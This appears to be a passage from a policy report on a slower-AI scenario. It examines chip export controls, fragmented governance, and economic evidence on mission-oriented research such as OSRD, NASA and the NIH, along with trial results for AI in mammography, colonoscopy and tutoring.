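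American policy partly fits this account. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and its legislative framework of March 2026 sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard. But AI companies have commercial reasons to want light rules and spend quickly, and they would probably have competed with one another even if China had no AI industry. The same governments agreed on an incident channel while their rivalry continued. Rivalry between blocs probably speeds AI up somewhat, but nobody has separated its effect from that of ordinary competition.

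### What chip controls did to Chinese AI

Export controls on chips are the best test so far of whether division slows AI. When the United States banned exports of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers. The United States banned those too a year later, but DeepSeek had already obtained some. It reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 of these slower chips, Nvidia's H800s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

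Chinese models lag American ones by about as much as China's shortage of compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. In the formula, a fivefold difference corresponds to about 9 points, or seven months at the recent pace. Epoch also measured an average lag of seven months. The match is partly luck, because Epoch tracked only some of the world's clusters, the average includes years when the index rose more slowly, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad and learned from American methods. Export controls did not create the whole gap, since American companies were ahead before 2022.

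Other measures make the gap look smaller. Global Times cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found in March 2026 that the best American model led by 2.7% in the ratings of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. On a rating of about 1,500, that is 40 points, so people would choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But Arena measures which answer people like, and may miss differences in long or difficult work.

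Scarce chips may also have pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens in autumn 2026, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A low price can also come from a smaller model or a thinner profit margin. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, so American laboratories can also benefit from any savings they bring.

Even if the controls slowed Chinese AI by several months, they did not necessarily slow AI as a whole. The most capable models came from American companies, which could buy chips that Chinese customers were not allowed to have. The controls would slow the frontier more if lost sales left Nvidia with less to invest in new chips, or if China cut off materials that chip makers need.

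### China's own mobile phone standard

China has already tried using its own technical standard. For third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which brought faster internet to phones, most countries used one of two standards, WCDMA or CDMA2000. The Chinese company Datang developed another, TD-SCDMA, with help from the German firm Siemens. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, accepted it in 2000.

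Suppliers took years to make TD-SCDMA equipment that worked well. China did not issue 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G network opened, and many observers thought the government was waiting for TD-SCDMA to mature. The government then assigned the standard to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and gave the foreign standards to two smaller ones. Phone makers had to build special models for a single operator. China Mobile began selling the iPhone in January 2014, more than four years after its rival China Unicom.

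China's separate standard, TD-SCDMA, delayed fast mobile internet for many Chinese customers but had little effect on the development of phones elsewhere. It also did not last, as China Mobile started its fourth-generation network in December 2013 with TD-LTE, a variant within the common international standard. Supporters of TD-SCDMA argue that the project taught Chinese companies how to develop and negotiate standards, which helped them later.

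A separate AI standard might do less damage than a separate phone standard, because a chatbot can answer a question without connecting to any other model. AI agents that trade or negotiate with one another would be more like phones, which are useless without a compatible network. If blocs chose incompatible rules for them, the agents would have fewer partners to deal with, even if the underlying models kept improving.

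### One institution or many

Scholars disagree about whether divided governance is a defect. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared proposals for a single international AI organisation with the history of other international institutions. A central body can have more political power, and it spares governments and companies from having to follow many forums. It can also stop countries from taking an issue to whichever forum suits them. In the 1980s, for example, rich countries moved intellectual property negotiations from the UN's specialised agency into trade talks, where they had more leverage.

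But a central body can be slow to act and hard to reform. It must also choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that design matters most and a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and advised governments to watch whether the separate bodies learned to work together.

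Later writers have mostly doubted that a central body is achievable. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, cite competition between states and the poor performance of existing international institutions, and would rather strengthen and coordinate the bodies that already exist. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, go further, defending decentralised governance as the best fit for a technology that changes quickly. They compare it to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails, and argue that overlapping efforts create "natural experiments", since some will work better than others. Andrea Renda of CEPS, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, later took part in the workshop that produced the slower scenario.

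An experiment is useful only if it runs and others can learn from it. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect, so nobody will find out how well the first version would have worked. In the kidney-disease example, the two blocs ran separate trials, but their doctors never exchanged error reports. Kerry and colleagues have in mind a network whose members share information and form coalitions, but the blocs in the slower scenario coordinate much less.

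The pace of AI depends more on what a central body does than on whether one exists. If it persuaded countries to accept one another's certificates, new products would spread faster, as a minority of the CEPS experts argued. If it enforced a limit on training, it could slow frontier AI far more than any division of compute would. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt needs the cooperation of every country able to train frontier models, because a single country outside the agreement could continue training them. Divided governance therefore makes the most effective way of slowing AI much harder to use.

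## What has mission-oriented research achieved, and when does it fail?

Much of the slower scenario's appeal comes from its public missions. Governments have run large research missions since the 1940s, and economists have measured the results of several. Most of that evidence comes from weapons, rockets and medicine, and none comes from AI.

### Two kinds of mission

In the 1980s the economist Henry Ergas compared how rich countries supported new technology. *Classifying Technology Policy from an Evolutionary Perspective* (Cantner and Pyka, 1999) credits him with dividing their policies into two types. Mission-oriented countries such as the United States, Britain and France made decisions centrally and concentrated their support, spending heavily on defence, aerospace and nuclear power. A typical product was Concorde, the supersonic airliner that only the British and French national airlines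 bought. Diffusion-oriented countries such as Germany and Switzerland helped many firms adopt new technology, for example by agreeing on industrial standards and by training workers, such as machinists who had to learn to run computer-controlled lathes.

According to the abstract of Ergas's *Does Technology Policy Matter?*, a public programme can benefit much of the economy if people and ideas move easily between firms. Otherwise, the results stay in the firm or industry that produced them. Ergas therefore thought that spreading new ideas was a bigger problem for governments than generating them.

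The economist Mariana Mazzucato has since broadened the word's meaning. She starts from "grand challenges" facing society and wants governments to make markets as well as fix them (Mazzucato 2017). In a 2018 report for the European Commission, she proposed that each mission should have a measurable target and a deadline, involve several industries and leave room for competing solutions. The OECD's 2021 definition covers regulation and other policies as well as research, provided they form a coordinated package with a well-defined objective. By that standard, a ministry that funds a diagnostic program but doesn't change how hospitals get paid for using it has carried out only part of a mission.

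The CEPS participants had Mazzucato's kind of mission in mind. Most of the good evidence is about Ergas's kind.

### How a mission runs

A government first turns a broad goal into a target. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States wanted to catch up in space. In May 1961 President Kennedy gave NASA a target that anyone with a television could check: to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the end of the decade.

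The agency in charge then assembles a portfolio of projects, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The American Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) did this during the Second World War. It signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices (Gross and Sampat, *America, Jump-Started*, 2023). Its work on microwave radar succeeded where earlier efforts had stalled, but its synthetic penicillin project failed despite early enthusiasm.

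Procurement determines who does the work and on what terms. NASA contracted out most of its research. Kantor and Whalley (2023) report in *Moonshot* that contractors employed 30,500 people on NASA work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. Universities accounted for only 1.7% of the people working for NASA that year.

During a mission, managers review projects and move money and researchers between them. OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it expected the rockets to matter only in later wars. Finally, someone has to end the mission. OSRD existed only for the war, and permanent agencies took over many of its remaining contracts. NASA continued after the Moon landing, but its share of federal spending fell from 4.4% in 1966 to under 2% in 1970.

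The invented kidney-disease mission, which aims to halve the number of undetected cases in ten years, would go through the same steps, but with more difficulty. Nobody can count undetected cases directly, so the mission would have to test a random sample of people at the start and again at the end. Its portfolio might include the AI retina program, a cheap urine test and letters inviting people at risk to a check-up. If the letters led to more detected cases per euro, a health ministry would have good reason to move money to them from the retina program, though a ministry whose job was to promote AI might not.

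### What wartime and medical research produced

When wartime spending peaked, almost one in eight American patents came from government-funded research. To study the long-run effects of this funding, Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each one county and one field of technology. They calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD and tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970.

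Before 1940, patenting followed the same trend in clusters that OSRD later funded heavily and in those it funded lightly. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD patents. The largest effects were around the radar laboratories at MIT and Harvard, in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. Communications patents there rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level. New firms and jobs also grew more in the counties and industries where OSRD had been active.

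Gross and Sampat think it unlikely that OSRD picked places that were about to grow rapidly anyway, because it chose projects for their short-term military use and gave little thought to civilian demand. Some of the gain may have come from inventors moving from other counties. American patenting in these technologies pulled ahead of foreign patenting, which suggests that the whole country gained, although Europe's postwar rebuilding may explain part of the gap.

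The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, runs a looser kind of mission. Most of its institutes cover a group of diseases or a part of the body, but scientists propose the projects and committees of other scientists score them. Each institute then funds applications in rank order until its money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is barely better than one just below it, so luck partly decides which fields get money.

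In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used this luck to measure the effect of funding. Suppose ten applications for one approach to diabetes fall close to the cut-off. On average five would succeed, so if seven do, the field has received a windfall of two grants. Comparing fields with larger and smaller windfalls, they estimate that an extra $10 million from the NIH leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies. They counted patents in related areas even if these didn't build directly on NIH research, so the estimate accounts for any private research that public money displaces.

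Half of those patents were for diseases other than the one the original grant targeted. A government that judged a cancer mission only by new cancer treatments could miss about half of what the research led to. But a patent is not a treatment, and the study does not measure whether patients lived longer.

### The race to the Moon

Kantor and Whalley looked for similar benefits from NASA's spending. NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at the relevant work, so their later growth might have happened without the contracts. To avoid this problem, Kantor and Whalley read declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology after 1957 and searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. This let them identify places and industries with suitable skills without relying on NASA's choices. They then compared manufacturing there with manufacturing elsewhere from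 1947 to 1992.

Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that employment and other measures of size grew by 35% to 50% in the favoured industries. There were no measurable gains in other industries in the same counties, or in neighbouring counties. The favoured firms got bigger without becoming much more productive. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports that each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

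These results changed a good deal before publication. According to Gross and Sampat, a 2022 version found a large effect per dollar. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 working paper put that effect at $1.60 and called the economic effects "meaningful". The final article, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025), calls them "only modest". Both the working paper and the final article found no wider technological benefits.

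Kantor's explanation is that NASA combined and sped up existing ideas, whereas wider benefits tend to come from new basic knowledge. The comparison with OSRD fits this explanation, since academic physicists led most of OSRD's major programmes, while NASA relied overwhelmingly on industrial contractors. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the OSRD study mainly counts patents and the NASA study looks at factory output.

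Whalley advises judging a mission by how much people value completing it. The Moon landing may well have been worth its cost to Americans in 1969 even if it did little for the average factory. By the same reasoning, a health mission has to improve health, and its backers shouldn't promise economic growth to make up for a weak medical case.

### Letting firms choose what to build

A government that buys innovation can specify the product it wants or invite firms to suggest their own ideas. In 2018 the US Air Force began doing both at once in a grant programme for small businesses. Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one, much as Azoulay and colleagues did with medical grants.

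Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, found that open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's use of new technology. Conventional awards, for products the Air Force had specified, had no positive effect on new technology and increased lock-in, meaning that winners came to depend on further awards from the same programme. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself contributed to the better results of open competitions, beyond any effect of attracting newer firms.

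The finding helps to separate choosing a problem from choosing its solution, which governments often confuse. Someone has to choose the problem a mission will address, but officials don't also have to choose the solution.

### Returns across the whole economy

Studies of single programmes can miss benefits that spread across a country. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to capture these by studying the budgets since the Second World War of five American agencies, including NASA, the NIH and the Defense Department. They identified large changes in research funding that were mostly unexpected and had no obvious link to the state of the economy, then tracked productivity (the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital) after these changes.

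More non-defence research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. By one estimate, government research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in American business productivity since the Second World War, and the yearly return on non-defence research is 140% to 210%.

The logic behind such a high figure is fairly simple. Economists treat the accumulated value of past research as a kind of capital. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that increasing non-defence research capital by 1% directly raises output by about 0.06%. This capital averaged only 3.9% of GDP, so the extra output per extra dollar is roughly:

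0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5

Each additional dollar of research capital adds about $1.50 a year to output. This return is high because the stock of research is small compared with the economy that uses it. The results for defence research were inconclusive, perhaps because secrecy keeps other firms from learning from it, or because the benefits take more than 15 years to appear.

Most of the additional non-defence money in this study went to NASA. This seems to conflict with the weak results for the Moon race, but the studies measure different things.

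| Study | Outcome measured | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and Sampat | Patents, new firms and jobs in particular places | Whether the patents made the economy more productive |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Patents by drug and biotechnology firms | Whether patients became healthier |
| Kantor and Whalley | Output, jobs and capital in manufacturing | Benefits outside manufacturing or from NASA's own laboratories |
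| Howell and colleagues | Commercial innovation and military use by applicants | Benefits to firms that never applied |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Productivity of American businesses as a whole | Which agency or project caused the gain |

If an idea from the space programme helped factories everywhere equally, a comparison between counties would not detect the benefit. The national gains might also have come mostly from the NIH and from basic research, whose budgets grew in the same period. The national estimate combines the agencies, so it can't show which explanation is right. It supports spending more on public research in general, but it doesn't show that missions are the best way to spend the money.

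### Missions with many customers

In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and reached the Moon. Presidents Obama and Biden later started a "Cancer Moonshot". The American death rate from cancer kept rising until about 1991 and has since fallen by roughly a third, partly because of better treatment and partly because fewer people smoke. Cancer is many diseases, so no single event will mark the end of the mission.

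*Public R&D and Social Challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) warns against using the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for tackling problems like climate change. In those projects the government set the technical requirements, paid for the work and was the only customer, and cost was a secondary concern. For climate change, millions of households and companies have to adopt the new technology, and most will do so only if it is cheap and suits their circumstances. The paper therefore recommends more decentralised programmes that support adoption as well as research.

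Improving education is even less like the Apollo program. NASA's engineers could test a rocket engine on a stand and measure its thrust. A mission to improve reading with AI tutors has to work in thousands of schools with different pupils, and teachers have to change their lessons to use the tutors. Parents and politicians may disagree about whether higher test scores are the right aim. A tutor that works in one school may not help in another where the computers are old and nobody has time to learn the program.

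Health is in between. A national health service can be the main customer for a diagnostic program, and doctors can check its results against later diagnoses. But finding a disease early helps only if patients then get treatment.

A mission can also succeed technically but fail as policy. For example, a programme could meet its target of detecting twice as many cases of kidney disease but help few patients because clinics have no free appointments. NASA did not face this problem with the Moon landing, because the landing itself was the goal.

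### Europe's missions and their critics

The European Commission launched five missions in September 2021 as part of Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme. They cover cancer, climate adaptation, oceans and waters, soil, and climate-neutral cities.

Some of the EU missions' targets are easier to check than others. The cancer mission aims to improve the lives of more than three million people by 2030. A claim to have met that target would be hard to disprove, because almost any programme improves somebody's life. The cities mission has a much more checkable target of 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030, but the Commission doesn't control transport or heating in those cities, and the contracts the cities draw up are not legally binding. In its July 2023 assessment, the Commission saw a promising start but wanted stronger political direction and more money from outside the research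 budget. The EU's missions depend on decisions by other governments, companies and residents, whereas NASA had its own money and chose its own contractors.

In *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank in Washington, calls missions the latest fad in innovation policy and objects to making them its central organising principle. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) offer a more detailed critique in their edited volume, *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*. They argue that officials lack the information to design good missions, that companies lobby to capture the money, and that advocates ignore what the same resources could have achieved elsewhere. They also doubt that missions can solve complex social problems at all.

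Advocates can answer some of these criticisms. Mazzucato's missions are meant to let many groups try different solutions, so officials need less technical knowledge than the critics suppose. The Air Force results support this kind of design. Advocates also point out that private investors back many failures for each success, and argue that a public portfolio should be judged the same way. Kantor and Whalley note that Apollo's defenders credit NASA with unusually good coordination and scientists with unusual effort.

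The reply to the lobbying objection is weaker. Companies also lobby for tax credits and ordinary subsidies, so missions are not uniquely vulnerable. But a ministry that keeps backing a failure can ask for more money, while an investor who does so eventually runs out. Competing solutions help only if the government stops funding the ones that fail.

### Testing the CEPS proposals

The group that worked on the slower scenario proposed policies for Europe in five areas. Aires Gomes and colleagues recognise that these policies would depend on competent procurement, steady funding and continual evaluation. Some of the proposals make these easier to achieve, and others make them harder.

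Publicly run computing capacity is probably the safest of the five, because it depends least on choosing the right mission. If one project fails, another can use the same chips. Japan's Fifth Generation project lacked this flexibility because it built special machines for a single method. But chips become outdated within a few years, so a one-time construction grant is not enough. The participants also worried that a central facility would attract cyberattacks.

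The agency in charge could learn from the NIH's funding rules by ranking applications for computing time and approving them in order until the capacity ran out. Researchers could later compare projects just above the cut-off with those just below it, which would give the EU a fairly good evaluation at almost no extra cost. This would be harder to do with shared data, because many teams can use the same records at once and nobody needs to be turned away, except to protect patients' privacy.

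The second proposal is a market of many small, specialised AI companies. The participants suggested tax incentives, easier access to capital and compulsory interoperability, so that products from different suppliers work together. They also wanted governments to be legally responsible for helping such firms grow. The Air Force study suggests adding open calls for ideas. For example, a hospital network could describe undetected kidney disease and let firms propose a retina program, a blood test or an approach the ministry had not considered.

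But missions tend to concentrate money, which is one of the traits Ergas identified. OSRD picked whoever could deliver good results fastest, and Middlesex County alone received about one in seven of its patents. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that too much of the money went to big business and a handful of universities. An EU mission that chose the strongest teams would face the same complaint from member states that received little. If it spread the money evenly to avoid this, the clusters that made wartime research productive might not form.

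Borsato and Lorentz (2025) explored part of this problem by simulating a monetary union of several countries. In their model, science funding in every country reduced differences in growth and limited monopolies. They concluded that governments should pair this funding with policies that create demand. The results depend largely on the model's assumptions, but the advice fits the CEPS scenario, in which small firms would need public customers as well as research grants.

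The third area is public trust. Participants wanted governments to publicise successful uses of AI, such as health diagnostics, and to explain its drawbacks as well as its benefits. They also proposed AI courses for workers, small business owners and the general public. Explaining the drawbacks would help build trust, but a ministry that needs a visible success has a reason to keep quiet about failures. It could guard against this by publishing its test for success before a project starts and having someone with no stake in the result do the evaluation.

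The fourth proposal, compulsory AI in some public services, could undermine the rigorous checks meant to accompany it. If every hospital had to start using a program on the same day, there would be no hospitals left for comparison. A government could avoid this by introducing the program in stages and choosing at random which hospitals go first. If those hospitals did no better than the ones still waiting, the government could drop the requirement before it became expensive. The participants also proposed experiments in particular sectors, with shared data and evaluation, whose lessons would guide later missions, and these are a better starting point than compulsion.

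The fifth group of policies, on Europe's ageing population, has little to do with research. Participants wanted to balance early retirement for some workers with voluntary longer careers for others, and to raise taxes on the firms that gain most from AI. Such a tax would be difficult to design because research often has unexpected beneficiaries, and a firm's profits may rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Taxing measured gains from AI would also discourage the adoption that the other policies are meant to encourage.

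Sustaining funding is a problem for all the research proposals. If the delays that Fieldhouse and Mertens found also applied in Europe, research funded in 2028 would not clearly raise productivity until 2036 at the earliest, after the seven-year EU budget that paid for it had ended. Politicians would have to renew the funding before they knew whether the research had worked. They could judge it by earlier signs, such as whether hospitals keep using a program after the subsidy ends.

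Continuity matters less if a short programme creates something that can sustain itself. Gross and Sampat found that the wartime clusters benefited from later government funding but didn't depend on it. That is encouraging for a government that can't promise twenty years of funding, although OSRD was far larger relative to American research than any EU mission is relative to European research.

The CEPS proposals don't specify what result would lead a government to end a mission, although the participants wanted funding to follow evidence and the report recommends expanding what works. A review with the power to close programmes would be unpopular with the small companies that depend on public contracts, and those companies would be spread across many constituencies.

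## What could slower AI do for health and education?

Trials in hospitals and schools take years, so most results available by late 2026 concern AI that developers have since replaced. These results are a good test of the slower scenario, in which AI improves only gradually but still brings large public benefits. If a program from 2021 can find more cancers, a health mission could use it without waiting for a better one.

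### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although most show no cancer and radiologists are scarce. Researchers led by Kristina Lång at Lund University tested whether AI could take over some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups in the MASAI trial.

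In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas. The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

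| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers among some 53,000 women, and they had 44% less reading to do.

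The result for cancers diagnosed between screenings is less certain. These interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme should leave few of them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

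The first two rows of the table add up to about 8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have made the two groups almost equally healthy. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra 1.2 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found more than two years later, or that would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind leads to needless treatment. The trial measured neither needless treatment nor deaths, so nobody yet knows how many lives this kind of screening saves.

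Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening anyway. Lång considers this fairly easy because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. The Swedish Cancer Society and public research funds paid for the trial of a private company's product. Funding such a trial is a cheaper way for a state to direct AI than building its own.

### When help weakens a doctor's skills

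During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight them on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

Zhou mainly discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of how doctors perform without AI once they are used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. Working without it, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's highlighting.

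The study compared different patients at different times, so something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. The second group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. But The Hospitalist reports that when the doctors did use AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Either the AI didn't help much, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If they had fewer, part of the drop was not due to lost skill.

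Wrong advice from AI can do harm straight away. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The experimenters included far more wrong suggestions than a real product would make, so we can learn little about ordinary practice from the size of the effect.

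These findings matter for the slower scenario because that scenario relies on people to supervise AI. A doctor who has lost the habit of looking carefully is less likely to catch what a program misses. Hospitals could watch for this by having doctors work without AI on randomly chosen days and comparing their results over time.

### Public data and AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 1971 scientists set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known shapes, with seven entries. Journals and research funders later required scientists to deposit their results there. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 entries. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each, replacing them would cost about $17 billion.

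Since 1994, researchers have also run a contest called CASP every two years. Entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer. In 2020 Google's AI company DeepMind won by a wide margin with AlphaFold 2, which it had trained on the archive. Many of the model's predictions were about as accurate as experiments. DeepMind published the code and, with a publicly funded European institute, put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free.

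Governments paid for the data because companies had little reason to. Publishing structures would have helped a company's competitors, and keeping them secret would have left it with too few to learn from. DeepMind put a large team of specialists and the necessary computing power to work on one problem for several years, which few university laboratories could have done.

AlphaFold gives some support to the slower scenario, because it was a specialised program and succeeded two years before ChatGPT appeared. But it doesn't fit the idea of a mission very well. Nobody in 1971 was collecting protein structures to train AI, and a programme with a ten-year target would have ended decades before the archive of those structures became useful for that purpose. A government that wants another AlphaFold may do better to pay for careful measurements that many people can use than to commission the AI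 itself.

The archive had no control over what companies did with its data. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it at first withheld the code, then released it for non-commercial use only. Aires Gomes and colleagues describe deals in which companies receive data in return for work on set objectives. Such deals would have given the public more say over AlphaFold 3, but they might also have kept out the thousands of researchers who used the archive without asking permission.

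Medical records would be harder to share than protein structures because patients have a right to privacy and hospitals record the same illness in different ways. Rivalry between blocs would make sharing harder still. Centres in the United States, Europe and Japan run the Protein Data Bank together. If the archive had been split between blocs, each bloc would have had less data to learn from. The CEPS experts who worked on geopolitics were mostly pessimistic about progress on global challenges.

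### AI tutors in randomised trials

In an experiment in autumn 2023, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version designed to protect learning, or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ordinary chatbot raised grades during practice by 48% and the protective version by 127%. When the pupils then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, because many had used it to get answers. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

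A school that looked only at the practice grades would have thought both tools were very successful, so good trials test pupils without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered only four 90-minute sessions, so it can't show what happens over a whole year.

AI can also help tutors. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 783 online mathematics tutors a tool that suggested what to say when a child made a mistake. The children were mostly from poorer families in the southern United States. They passed a short test on the topic at the end of 66% of sessions with the tool, compared with 62% without it. For the lowest-rated tutors, the rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

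The gain did not clearly carry over to end-of-year tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year with the tool might raise those scores by 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 51st percentile. The trial lasted only two months, and most children switched between tutors with and without the tool, so it was poorly suited to detecting a larger effect.

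Newer trials report bigger gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered about 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics, whose classes were randomly assigned to start using AI at once or a term later. Instructors designed their own tools, such as simulated clients for students to interview and coaches that asked questions. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did. That would move an average student to about the 60th to 63rd percentile. But the confidence intervals are wide, and their lower ends are close to zero.

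Li and colleagues attribute the success to letting instructors design the tools. Their trial can't confirm this, because no class received a ready-made tool for comparison. The explanation does fit the view of the CEPS participants, who thought people have to learn through practice how AI can help them in their own field. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish experiment.

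Pupils in England who revised for science exams with an AI tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils without AI, according to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). But 31% of all the pupils never took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the group without AI. If weaker pupils were more likely to leave one group than the other, the estimate is wrong.

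Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested closer supervision in a trial of 165 pupils, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Human tutors checked every message that Google's model drafted and rewrote it if necessary. Pupils guided by the model did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. This is safe but expensive, since a tutor still has to read every message.

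### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's president, Alar Karis, announced a national programme called AI Leap in February 2025. The education ministry, companies and private donors support it. It trains teachers, gives schools access to AI tools and helps them agree on when pupils may use AI. In its first school year, pupils in grades 10 and 11 also got ITI, a learning app that uses questions to guide them towards an answer.

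Ivo Visak runs the programme. In *Ivo Visak*, a column for the public broadcaster ERR, he reported that about 12,500 pupils opened an account and that 4,000 to 5,700 used the app each month in spring 2026. Pupils rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average, and their most common complaint was that it asked too many questions. In ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*, Visak said pupils had told the programme that the app had potential but was "really annoying".

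Estonian pupils dislike the tutor design that protected learning in Turkey, and they can open a chatbot that simply gives the answer. Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu, who leads the study of the programme's effects, thinks that pupils may not prefer the tool that teaches them more, according to Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*. This is a serious problem for any public tutor, because a ministry can choose which app to pay for but has little control over what pupils use at home.

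Schools also started from very different positions. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), based on interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools, reports the gap between the schools as its most surprising finding. In some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password.

The usage figures do not show whether pupils learned more. Vocational schools joined a year after the general ones, a step that Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) describes as long-awaited. A simple comparison between the two kinds of school would be misleading because they teach different pupils and courses. A random order of entry would have allowed a fair comparison. AI Leap has published an independent analysis of its risks by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which covers data use, technology partners and school culture as well as the app.

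### Would a better model help?

Some benefits require better AI, but others require institutions that can use existing AI and would be available even if AI stopped improving.

Diagnosis from written cases seems to belong mostly to the second kind. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot on an X-ray is easy to check, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Doctors would have the same difficulty with an even better model unless they learned when to trust it.

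In education, too, better models have not clearly produced more learning. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between studies of newer and older versions of ChatGPT. Teaching tasks may rarely need the extra ability. The comparison is indirect, though, because the studies also differed in their students and methods.

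A newer version of an AI program for reading mammograms improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian data to compare it with the version used in the MASAI trial. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

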